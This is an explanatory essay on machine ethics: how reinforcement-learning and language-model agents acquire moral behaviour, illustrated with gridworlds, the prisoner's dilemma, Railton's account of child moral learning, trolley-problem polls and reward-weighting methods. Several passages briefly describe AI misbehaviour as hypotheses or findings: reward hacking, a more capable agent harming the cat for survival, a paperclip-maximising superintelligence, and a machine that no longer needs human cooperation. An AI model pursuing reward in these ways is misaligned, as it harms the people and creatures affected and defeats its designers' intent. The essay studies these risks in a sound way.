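# How artificial agents learn ethical behaviour from interaction, and whether it carries over to harder tasks and more capable agents

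## What it means for an agent to learn ethical behaviour

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial agents can behave acceptably towards people and one another. An artificial agent is any program or robot that chooses actions in an environment, such as a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a living room or a language model working through a company's email. These choices are often routine. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit describe how a card company's computer flagged Allen's credit card as suspicious at a filling station almost 2,000 miles from his home, because there was no trail of purchases leading there. They then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a loved one a life-saving operation.

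A designer can write moral rules into an artificial agent, or the agent can learn its behaviour from rewards, interaction with other agents and human feedback. Much recent work takes the second approach. Because nobody wrote down what the agent ends up following, it may behave well in training for any of several reasons, and some of those reasons no longer lead to good behaviour once the situation changes.

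### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more of it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a simple simulated world in which a robot shares a grid of squares with a cat that wanders at random. The *state* is the information available to the robot at a given moment, here the five-by-five patch of squares around it. The *actions* are to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. The *reward* is one point for every step on which the robot still works. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the cat removes it from the grid. An episode ends when the robot is harmed or after 500 steps, whichever comes first.

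The robot's *policy* is its mapping from states to actions: with the cat on this square, move left. Its *return* is the reward it collects from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

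One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks at random, because otherwise it might never find a better one. The estimates fit in a table when the environment is small, but in a large environment a neural network computes them. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) explains that the network lets the agent use past experience in states it has never seen. Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by estimated value.

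The robot's reward has no term for the cat's welfare. Bussmann and colleagues found that the more selfishly they trained the robot, the more often it harmed the cat, and the better it survived, because the cat was the only danger on the grid. A comparison robot, trained to lose 100 points whenever it harmed the cat, did so less often. That penalty is a simple *moral reward*, a term that scores the ethics of an action separately from success at the task. It discourages harm but doesn't rule it out. Leaving discounting aside, 100 points equal 100 steps of survival, so a robot that stood to gain 150 steps from the cat's removal would still get more total reward by harming it.

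### The prisoner's dilemma

The cat does not learn or bargain, but many moral problems involve others who are also making choices. The standard model of these problems is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player case, each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. In the version below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

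| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players meet only once. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one point more either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

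Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice for A, because A's move in one round can affect what B does in later rounds. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that B cooperates until A first defects and then defects for good. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If A defects from the start, it earns 4 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one third or more. At δ = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 13 for defecting. The threshold is the same if B plays tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move.

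Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Against a partner who always defects, defection remains the best reply. If both players know which round is the last, defection is the best choice in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In addition, a learning agent can respond to its partner's past actions only if its state includes a record of them. Tennant and colleagues note that agents trained purely on their own game reward often settle into mutual defection in social dilemmas, whereas human players find ways to cooperate.

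When δ is high, a wholly selfish agent has reason to cooperate with a partner who retaliates, so a long run of cooperation is weak evidence that the agent's policy gives any weight to the partner's welfare.

### Rules, learning and hybrids

*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner with Jason Zinser, introduced much of the vocabulary that academics use to discuss building ethics into machines. In an interview published as *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled starting with the technical question of whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory recommends. This approach later became known as "top-down", notably in Wallach and Allen's book *Moral machines* (2009).

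Wallach (2007) defines a top-down design in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* as one in which an explicit ethical theory or set of rules governs how the system evaluates each course of action. The theory or rules might be utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. In a bottom-up design, the engineer sets up an environment in which an agent explores, learns and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, or in which simulated evolution selects among many agents. A hybrid design combines explicit principles with learning.

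People can read hand-written rules, regulators can check them, and the system can cite them to explain a decision. Such rules also work tolerably well where few situations can arise. Allen distinguishes "operational morality", where designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and specify the right response to each, from "functional morality", where the machine itself has to detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. The arguments against hand-written rules mostly concern machines that need functional morality because they work in open environments.

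The terms used in ethical rules are hard to define. Asimov's first law forbids harm, but nobody has produced a definition of harm that works for a surgical robot, a lending program and a nursery assistant alike. Rules also need many exceptions. Allen gives the example of a rule never to borrow a tool without asking, which a decent agent would sometimes break and might even have a duty to break. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's own plots, a robot is caught between two laws, so its task goes undone and its human colleagues are in danger. A designer can rank the rules to settle such conflicts, but, as Tennant and colleagues point out, members of the same society would rank them differently. Theories with a single principle avoid these conflicts but are hard to compute, because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Designers can still feasibly aim for what Allen and colleagues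 call "bounded morality", which is inoffensive behaviour as long as events stay within what the designers predicted.

Language models weaken part of this objection. A developer can now tell a model in ordinary English to protect people's privacy, without formally defining it. Tennant and colleagues class such instructions as top-down, but the model learns how to interpret "privacy" in training, so the hard part, working out what the word means, is now learned.

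An agent that learns copes better with situations nobody listed in advance, and it can pick up preferences that people hold but cannot state. However, Allen observed that it is often unclear why a complex learned system produced a particular outcome. Learning also takes a great deal of experience, and Tennant and colleagues add that it does not guarantee that the agent has acquired the intended values. The agent may instead engage in reward hacking, earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

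This is the appeal of hybrid methods, which combine fixed principles with learning. Allen imagined an agent that acts on trained reactions, then reviews them more slowly against principles and retrains them when they have gone wrong. Tennant and colleagues place the field's methods on a continuum, and the middle contains any method that fixes a principle in advance and lets the agent learn how to act on it. The principle can be a constraint on permitted actions, a term in the reward, or a written text that guides feedback to a language model. The robot with the 100-point penalty is a hybrid by this standard, because a person decided that harming the cat is bad and the robot learned how to avoid it.

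Reviews of machine ethics up to 2020 tended to leave out reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) addresses this gap with a systematic search that began from 605 results. Among the relevant papers, 22 changed the reward function to obtain ethical behaviour and eight changed the policy, with a few doing both. The test settings are small and varied. In one, an agent plays Pac-Man under a rule against eating the ghosts. In another, agents find rubbish in their path and must carry it to a bin, although throwing it at each other would be quicker. Few research teams shared a setting, and most compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethical component. These studies therefore support the claim that a suitable reward can change an agent's behaviour in a small environment, but they provide much less evidence about which way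 of specifying ethics works best.

### Good conduct and the reasons for it

Early writers set a modest goal. Allen and colleagues wanted artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents", and set aside whether a machine could actually be one. Later work split that goal in two. *Moral performance* is producing ethically acceptable acts or judgements, for whatever reason. *Moral competence* is producing them because the agent responds to the morally relevant features of the situation. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues focused on this distinction in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, warning that a language model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

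In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), their co-author Joshua May gave the example of lying to a spouse. Whether the lie is acceptable depends partly on whether it protects a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday. An agent that condemned lies on Mondays and excused them on Tuesdays could still score well on a test if the unacceptable lies happened to be told on Mondays and the acceptable ones on Tuesdays.

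*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes whether "competence" is the right word for language models as a contested question, and recommends keeping it separate from the empirical study of what models produce. The empirical findings are also disputed. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found several models significantly worse than people at spotting moral features among irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes such results partly to open-ended questions that fail to draw out what models can do.

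A definition in terms of behaviour avoids some of these problems. *Principled behaviour* follows the same moral consideration when wording, payoffs, stakes or setting change. This is close to what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) calls a coherent policy, one whose verdicts respond to changes in the morally relevant features and otherwise stay the same. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent decides whether to recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer. Rewording the scenario should not change the recommendation. Raising the price from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension may reverse it, but the recommendation should not switch back as the price rises further. An agent that recommends the plan at a low price, declines at a higher one and recommends it again at a still higher one is not following a recognisable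 principle.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how to test why an agent cooperates. An agent that has always cooperated with a cooperative partner, in a program that always listed "cooperate" first, may simply be choosing the first option. It may also be avoiding retaliation, or avoiding leaving a cooperating partner with nothing. If it is choosing the first option, it will defect when the order of the options is reversed. If it cooperates only for fear of retaliation, it will defect when told that this is the final round. A third test changes the payoffs so that defection no longer lowers the partner's payoff. An agent whose only moral consideration was the partner's loss should then defect to gain the extra point, so if it keeps cooperating, it must have had another reason.

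A consistently ruthless agent could also pass, so passing would not mean that the agent's principle is good. Libert and colleagues therefore describe coherence as a minimum requirement for alignment and leave open which moral principles an agent should have.

### Harder tasks and stronger agents

Learned behaviour generalises when it carries over to situations that were not in training. Generalisation can fail because the task has changed or because the agent has, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

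*Task complexity* is how many steps, agents, options and realistic details a task involves. It increases when the robot that has learned to avoid the cat is moved to a real house with two children, a staircase and an owner who has told it to hurry. The robot is no more capable than before, but it can now do harm in many more ways, most of which look nothing like a collision on a grid.

*Capability* is how well an agent can achieve its aims, good or bad. Here the grid stays the same, but a stronger learner replaces the robot. If the reward counts only survival, a weak learner may leave the cat alone because it has never discovered that the grid is safer without one. A stronger learner discovers this and harms the cat. If the reward also counts the cat's safety, the added skill could help the robot find a route that keeps both of them unharmed. Greater capability can therefore improve or worsen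 conduct, depending on what the agent learned to pursue.

Language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions in an environment as well as answer questions, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. During tasks this long, they are likely to face situations their training never covered, and to act so quickly that people have little chance to check each choice. Developers also tend to give the hardest tasks to the strongest agents, so complexity and capability usually rise together, and people cannot tell from a lapse alone whether the task's complexity or the agent's capability was responsible.

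## The argument from how children learn

Children learn to judge far more situations than anyone explains to them. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that machines could acquire ethics in much the same way. He wants machines to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately to them, an ability close to moral competence. He doubts that programmers could write this ability in, for much the same reasons that count against hand-written rules, but proposes that it could develop as part of general intelligence, as he believes it does in children.

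### From prediction to ethics

Railton starts with language. Children become fluent with little explicit teaching, and many theorists concluded that they must have an innate grammar. Railton answers that infants hear a great deal of speech and learn from it by prediction. Within weeks of birth they form expectations about which sounds follow which, and they pay closer attention when a sequence surprises them, which shows them where their expectations need correcting. Machines can learn this way too, since computer programs pick up grammatical structure from large bodies of text without being given the grammar.

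Infants have to predict people as well as sounds. They can often predict where an adult's hand will go more accurately by realising that the adult wants a cup than by expecting the hand to keep moving in a straight line. By nine months, infants can work out goals from behaviour. At first they may use their own minds as a guide to other people's, but this fails whenever the other person wants or believes something different. To predict better, they have to model the other person's aims from that person's point of view. Infants also watch how adults treat third parties, and prefer to learn from adults who seem reliable and competent. Railton compares this to the way foraging animals combine a map centred on themselves with one that has no centre.

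None of this learning could start without trust. An infant cannot check its eyes and ears independently, because any check would rely on them, so it has to trust them first and adjust as errors appear. It also has to trust people first, because if it relied on nobody until they had proved reliable, it would miss the experiences it needs to learn whom to rely on. Railton likens this default trust to a cooperative opening move, as in tit for tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Bad experiences can reduce the trust later. In the meantime it makes cooperation possible, and cooperation gives the child access to what other people know, above all through language.

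Railton argues that by this stage the child has much of what ethical judgement requires. When an adult knocks over a tower of blocks, the child needs to know whether it was an accident in order to predict what the adult will do next. The same fact helps settle whether the adult deserves blame. Children who understand other minds better also get on better with their peers, even after researchers control for other abilities. Brain-imaging reviews link ethical judgement to the default network, a set of regions that also supports memory, imagining possible futures and inferring other people's thoughts. Railton cautions that it is too early to say definitively how the brain produces ethical judgements.

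If ethics develops from general capacities, an artificial agent with similar starting dispositions and enough social experience might acquire it too, even without human feelings. Railton also suggests that ethics acquired this way would be hard to remove. If ethical sensitivity and understanding of the world develop from the same capacities, removing one would damage the other, whereas a separate set of moral rules could be removed without making the agent less intelligent.

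### Helpful toddlers and harmful rules

In their second year, children who can barely walk will try to help an adult, even a stranger, who is failing at a task. They do it without encouragement or any promise of reward. After completing a task with a new partner, toddlers also share what they have gained. Railton notes that two-year-olds solve problems on their own about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but that even adult chimpanzees do not spontaneously work together on shared tasks and divide the rewards.

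At three or four, children across a range of cultures question rules that they consider harmful or unfair. Railton gave an example in the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). If a substitute teacher tells the class to raise their hands before speaking, the children do so. If the teacher tells them to jab a pencil into the child beside them, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. The teacher has the same authority in both cases, so the children are not simply obeying authority.

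These findings show that young children help and object without being rewarded, but not that they came to care about others by learning to predict them. An inherited disposition to help would produce the same behaviour, with the child using prediction only to work out what help the adult needs. This is compatible with Railton's account, because he treats curiosity and default trust as "priors", starting dispositions that the learner brings to experience. A machine would have to get these dispositions from its designers or its training. Social learning also has what Railton calls a dark side: as children become more sophisticated, they come to favour people they see as members of their own group.

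### The classroom polls

Railton polled students in his large ethics lectures over a number of years to find out what adults draw on when they make quick moral judgements. The students answered confidentially on handheld keypads. In each scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one other person. Railton also asked how students' trust in a roommate would change if they learned that the roommate had taken that action.

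| Scenario | The action | Typical verdict | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley to a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% say do it | Mostly none |
| Loop | Divert it to a sidetrack that rejoins the main track, where one worker's body stops it | About 80% say do it | Mostly none |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge to stop it | About 75% say don't | 70–80% would trust less |
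| Beckon | Beckon to a large man so that he steps in front of it | 60–70% say don't | Much as in Footbridge |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which leads another worker to step onto it | 70–90% say do it | Much as in Switch |

Railton devised Beckon to test the popular explanation that people judge Switch and Footbridge differently because they recoil from using their own muscles to kill someone. Beckoning takes no force and happens at a distance, yet most students still reject it. Luring someone to his death with a gesture doesn't seem to explain their objection either, since Wave involves that too and most accept it. Railton hypothesises that students imagine what kind of person would do such a thing. When asked how they would feel on approaching the victim's family, they mostly expected regret and guilt after Switch, Loop and Wave, but regret and shame after Footbridge and Beckon.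 He takes shame as a sign that they think the act would reveal a bad character.

The pattern recurs each year, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one class, and it counts against physical force as the whole explanation. Railton calls the polls "suggestive only" because they were not controlled experiments. They also cannot establish that students judge character before they reach a verdict. About the same share of students would trust the pusher less as say that pushing is wrong, so their trust answers may follow from their verdicts. Railton points out that only about 5% would trust the pusher more, although 25–30% say one should push. But few students would trust the person in Switch more either, although about 80% approve of that action.

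An older explanation also fits four of the five scenarios. In Footbridge and Beckon the victim's death is the means of saving the five, whereas in Switch and Wave it is a side effect. Loop is the exception, because most students approve even though the worker's body has to stop the trolley. Railton acknowledges in a note that the order in which people hear the scenarios may influence their verdicts on Loop.

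Railton also asked students whether self-driving cars should swerve to save five pedestrians. Between 70% and 80% consistently approved when swerving would kill one bystander. When it would kill the car's occupant, approval rose over several years from 35% to 65%. He suggests that students stopped thinking of the car as a person with a character and started thinking about general rules. Other changes over those years, such as growing familiarity with the debate, could also explain the rise.

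### What a human learner acquires

Railton describes moral knowledge as a large body of intuitive understanding, similar to common sense. Others have proposed more specific accounts of what a child learns. Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), argues that children learn rules and use statistical inference to work out what the rules cover. A central question is why most people read a rule such as "don't break promises" as forbidding them to break promises, rather than requiring them to stop anyone from breaking promises.

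Nichols's answer is the *size principle*: when nested hypotheses all fit the evidence, the smallest is the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who picks one die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls a number below six 12 times in a row. Any of the dice could produce this result, but the chance of a number below six on each roll is 5/6 for the six-sided die and 5/10 for the ten-sided one. After 12 such rolls, the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely as the ten-sided one.

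The same reasoning applies to a child who hears adults condemn people for breaking promises but never for letting others break them. Suppose half of the condemned cases would involve letting others break promises if the wider rule, which forbids both, were in force. Each case of someone breaking a promise then doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule, and five cases make them 32 to 1. People may need even less evidence. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that after a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, participants inferred a rule against causing it but not against allowing it. They suggest that people expect a new rule to have this form because most rules they learn do.

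A second kind of account concerns learned feelings about actions. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) and *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) borrow a distinction from reinforcement learning. A *model-based* system predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates the result. A *model-free* system stores a value for the action itself, based on how it turned out before, as a Q-learning agent does. Crockett explains that when a young child hits or pushes someone, punishment or the victim's distress usually follows, so the action acquires a negative value. That value persists when the circumstances change. An adult on the footbridge can therefore calculate that pushing one person to their death would save five and still feel that pushing is wrong.

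Crockett adds a third system, which reflexively stops a person from following a line of thought once it reaches something terrible. A person can ignore a death that is a side effect and still count the lives saved. But when the death is the means, the rescue comes after it on the same line of thought, so both drop out of consideration. This would explain the verdicts on Beckon and Wave without assuming that people judge character, but it would not explain the approval of Loop.

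People can also learn how far to rely on rules in general. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people across four experiments realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and weighing costs against benefits, and showed them the outcome of each choice. The cost–benefit option always turned out well for one group, and following the rule always turned out well for the other. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the first group and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second. The learning carried over to donation decisions, which is hard to explain if participants had learned only about particular actions.

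These accounts can all be partly right, since May argues that children learn the basic rules from what adults tell them and many of the exceptions, such as white lies, from experience. But the accounts have different implications for machines. A machine that learned only model-free values would avoid pushing people but might not avoid releasing a trapdoor under them. One that inferred rules from condemned examples would learn what its teachers condemn.

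### Moral gridworlds

Julia Haas, who later led the *Nature* paper on moral competence, proposed a way to turn this psychology into training environments. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Haas thinks the human mind constantly assigns value, both to things like food or fire and to abstract things such as equality. If morality rests on this process, reinforcement learning, which also works by assigning value, might extend to moral questions. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* sets out Haas's plan to study human moral cognition using principles from reinforcement learning, then use the results to design artificial agents.

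The agents would learn in "moral gridworlds", small simulated environments that each present a moral problem. Haas's main example concerns fairness and uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though this costs them money, so the agent has to weigh profit against fairness.

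What such an agent learns depends on its reward. Suppose there are ten coins to split and the agent's only reward is the coins it keeps. The other player accepts an offer of one coin 10% of the time, four coins 80% of the time and five coins 95% of the time. These offers earn the agent an average of 0.9, 4.8 and 4.75 coins respectively, so it will learn to offer four coins rather than one or five. That looks fairly generous, but with a partner who accepts anything, the same agent would learn to offer one coin. If the reward also includes a term for fairness, the agent may keep making fair offers even to that partner, but then a designer has supplied the concern for fairness.

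Training an agent against human players is slow and expensive. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) replaces them with a computer model of how people respond in the Ultimatum Game, and reinforcement-learning agents learn about fairness by playing against it. The model's account of human reactions therefore limits how fair the agents can learn to be.

### Whether learned intuitions are reliable

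Even if machines learned ethics as children do, they could learn the wrong ethics. May objects that children in Nichols's account learn mainly from what parents or society treat as a violation, which may not be a good guide to what is wrong. A child who hears people condemn theft only when the victim belongs to their own community could rationally infer a bad rule, that stealing from outsiders is acceptable. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study also learned sensibly, but came to trust opposite strategies because the researchers had assigned them to different groups.

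*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* raises a related objection explicitly against Railton. It accepts that sophisticated learning systems produce moral intuitions, but denies that this entitles philosophers to rely on an intuition without giving reasons to trust it.

Railton accepts that learned intuitions can be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that ethics cannot be a matter of sampling opinion, because average opinion has changed greatly over the past few centuries and is probably still mistaken in places. He wants machines that remain uncertain, question the goals people give them, and learn from criticism. To show how criticism can work, May describes how many Americans who disapproved of homosexuality came to love and respect friends and relatives who later came out as gay. They noticed that their disapproval was inconsistent with this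 love and respect, and changed their general view. An artificial agent could correct itself this way only if it treated inconsistency as a reason to change and some of its existing attitudes were good enough to correct the others.

### Understanding others and caring about them

The harder question for Railton's argument is whether intelligence brings concern for other people or only the ability to model them. Suppose three agents each correctly predict that an action will lose them one point and gain someone else five. The first gives the other person's benefit the same weight as its own, so it values the action at 5 − 1 = 4 and helps. The second gives that benefit no weight, so it values the action at −1 and does nothing. The third gives it a weight negative enough that it would give up points to harm the other person. All three have the same accurate model of the other person, and better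 predictions would not change their weights. A skilled fraudster likewise understands what the victim hopes for and believes, but uses that understanding to cheat them.

Railton separates the two abilities when he writes that an artificial system can do without human feeling if it models others' internal states and "can accord intrinsic weight to others' imputed goals". Learning to predict may well produce the first ability, but the second must come from something else. In his account of children, it comes from the disposition to cooperate by default.

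An experiment with artificial agents shows how a designer can supply this weight. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated world modelled on studies in which toddlers put aside a toy to help an adult. A tall agent can pick and digest any fruit. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs. The tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow, so the short agent has to show it by trying and failing to pick one. The tall agent helps by picking that fruit and dropping it. The tall agent can't eat while crossing the desert between the two kinds of fruit, so the researchers widened the desert to make helping a greater sacrifice.

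The tall agent's reward at each moment was

r′ = r − β max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where r is the reward from its own fruit and each R is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. The tall agent therefore lost reward whenever it had recently done better than the short one, and β set how much. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents in the same way, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then tested them on deserts up to 20 squares wide, though training had stopped at 15. As the desert widened, the first agent consistently helped more than the second, and the third did not help at all.

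The agents differed in how much they helped because the researchers gave them different values of β. Mao and colleagues did not test how the most helpful agent responded to rising costs when nobody needed help, so they say that even this agent may have been generally inflexible. They doubt the agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

Railton's main evidence that ethical sensitivity and intelligence are connected is research in which psychopaths show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others. This contradicts the popular image of the psychopath as a brilliant, controlled schemer. But these deficits and the lack of ethical sensitivity may have a common cause in the human brain, in which case they would be weak evidence about a machine with a different design. Railton acknowledges that people with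 "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and succeed over the long term by exploiting others.

He replies that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is easier than building one, and that building one is closer to the goal of AI research. No known human society consists mainly of people who play trust games purely out of self-interest, and he reports that the most successful communities depart furthest from that strategy. Self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely sooner by pooling their data than by withholding it for strategic advantage. This is a good argument that a group does better when its members cooperate, but it doesn't show that each member does better by cooperating, because a defector in a social dilemma can benefit from everyone else's cooperation.

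Nick Bostrom states the opposing view in general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal, and it would study human psychology carefully if that helped it make more of them. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. Railton could accept it and still expect machines that learn among cooperative partners to become cooperative. How agents' conduct changes as they become more capable is a separate, empirical question.

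Railton ends his chapter with a reply to the fear of superintelligence, though he does not argue against the thesis directly. He argues that a society whose members cooperate will in the long run know more and adapt better than one built on domination, so humans are worth more to intelligent machines "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder". He admits that this is speculation. On this argument, a machine has a reason to cooperate only while humans have something useful to contribute, and one that far surpassed them might not need their help. A machine that valued human interests for their own sake would still have a reason to protect them.

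In the interview, Railton says he knows of no way to guarantee safety. He favours giving machines some moral independence anyway, because machines without it would obey malicious people. He hopes that a "moral core", a lasting responsiveness to morally relevant features, would keep guiding machines as they became more intelligent. He describes this core as something people have to build.

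## Rewarding moral conduct

To build concern for others into an agent's reward, a designer must express a moral view in numbers and decide how much weight to give them relative to success at the task. Mao and colleagues did both for their fruit-picking agents. Other researchers have tried to turn whole moral theories into rewards and to prove how much weight an agent must give them.

### Ethics as a hidden reward

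Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, assume there is one true ethical reward function, which the agent cannot see. The agent starts with beliefs about this function and can improve them, for example by asking someone. Abel and colleagues prefer this to hand-written rules because a rule-based system cannot reason about anything its designers left out. They model the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent cannot observe part of the state and values an action partly for what it reveals.

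The simplest example, Cake or Death, comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The agent doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and considers each equally likely. If baking is ethical, baking a cake earns 1 point. If killing is ethical, killing three people earns 3. The wrong choice earns nothing. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical without losing points. Baking straight away earns 0.5 points on average, killing straight away earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2, so the best policy is to ask.

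Abel and colleagues regard this behaviour as sensible, but it depends on the companion. If the agent has nobody to ask, its best policy is to kill, because the reward does not penalise killing when it is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, add that if the companion says killing is ethical, the agent kills, which is morally right within the model.

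In the other example, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. A short route through the fire will probably destroy the robot. A long route avoids the fire but gives the object a 5% chance of burning. The robot does not know whether its owner values the object or the robot more, and asking lowers its score by half a point. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, but their figures support this only for some starting beliefs. They value the long route at 5.7 whatever the owner prefers, and the short route at 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot matters more. A robot that thinks both equally likely averages at most 5.6 by asking, so it should take the long route without asking. Asking can be the best choice only if the robot is already more than 62.5% sure that the object matters more.

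A similar calculation determines what an agent will do to learn about ethics. Abel and colleagues argue that it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the potential harm would be too great. This holds only if the agent already assigns some probability to the experiments being seriously wrong. Its designers therefore have to supply a good deal of ethics before it starts to learn, either by writing the candidate rewards or by estimating them from human judgements.

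### Two moral theories as rewards

Utilitarian theories judge an action by how much wellbeing it produces in total, whereas deontological theories judge it by whether it respects certain duties. Tennant and colleagues use a simple reward for each in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and have also used such rewards to fine-tune language models. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs:

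utilitarian reward to A = A's payoff + B's payoff

The deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against someone who has just cooperated:

deontological reward to A = −p if A defects and B cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0

With the payoffs used earlier, the utilitarian reward is 6 when both players cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. A's reward is therefore 2 points higher if it cooperates than if it defects, whatever B does, so the dilemma disappears. But A will also cooperate with a partner who always defects, because a total of 4 is better than the total of 2 they would get if both defected. A then gets a payoff of 0 in every round while the partner gets 4.

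The deontological reward does not leave A open to exploitation in this way, since it never penalises defecting against a constant defector. If A also receives its own game payoff, defecting against a partner who always cooperates gains it one point but incurs a penalty of p, so cooperation is the better choice whenever p is above 1. However, two agents that both start by defecting incur no penalty and can go on defecting for ever, because the duty forbids betrayal but does not require anyone to cooperate first.

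If A's partner always cooperates, both rewards can produce the same unbroken cooperation. The difference appears only when A meets a partner who defects.

### How large the ethical weight must be

When a duty is written as a penalty, such as the 100 points for harming the cat, an agent can still gain by breaking it if the reward is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address cases where no reward should outweigh the duty, such as a robot that has to buy an object and should never decide to steal it.

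They begin by keeping the task reward and the moral reward separate. The moral reward has a normative part, which penalises breaking a requirement, and an evaluative part, which rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical only if it does as well as possible on both parts, so an agent cannot make up for broken requirements with good deeds. The policy they want is the ethical one with the highest task return. To get it, they train the agent on a single number:

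total reward = task reward + w × moral reward

Here w is the ethical weight. The problem is to find a w at which the policy with the highest total return is also the best ethical policy.

Suppose a robot can take one of two paths. Path A gives a task reward of 10 and no moral reward, while path B gives a task reward of 6 and a moral reward of 2. If the moral reward is weighted by w, B's total is 6 + 2w, which is higher than A's only if w exceeds 2. In general, w must exceed the task return the agent gives up by acting ethically, divided by the moral return it gains, and this must hold against every unethical policy.

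The algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoids checking every policy this way. It finds the policies that would be best at some value of w, takes the two with the highest moral returns, and calculates the weight at which their totals are equal. Any larger weight makes the more ethical one the best policy overall. They tried it on the game in which an agent finds rubbish in its path. The agent gains 10 moral points for putting the rubbish in a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies are best at some weight:

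| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish out of the way, even at the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid throwing it at the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

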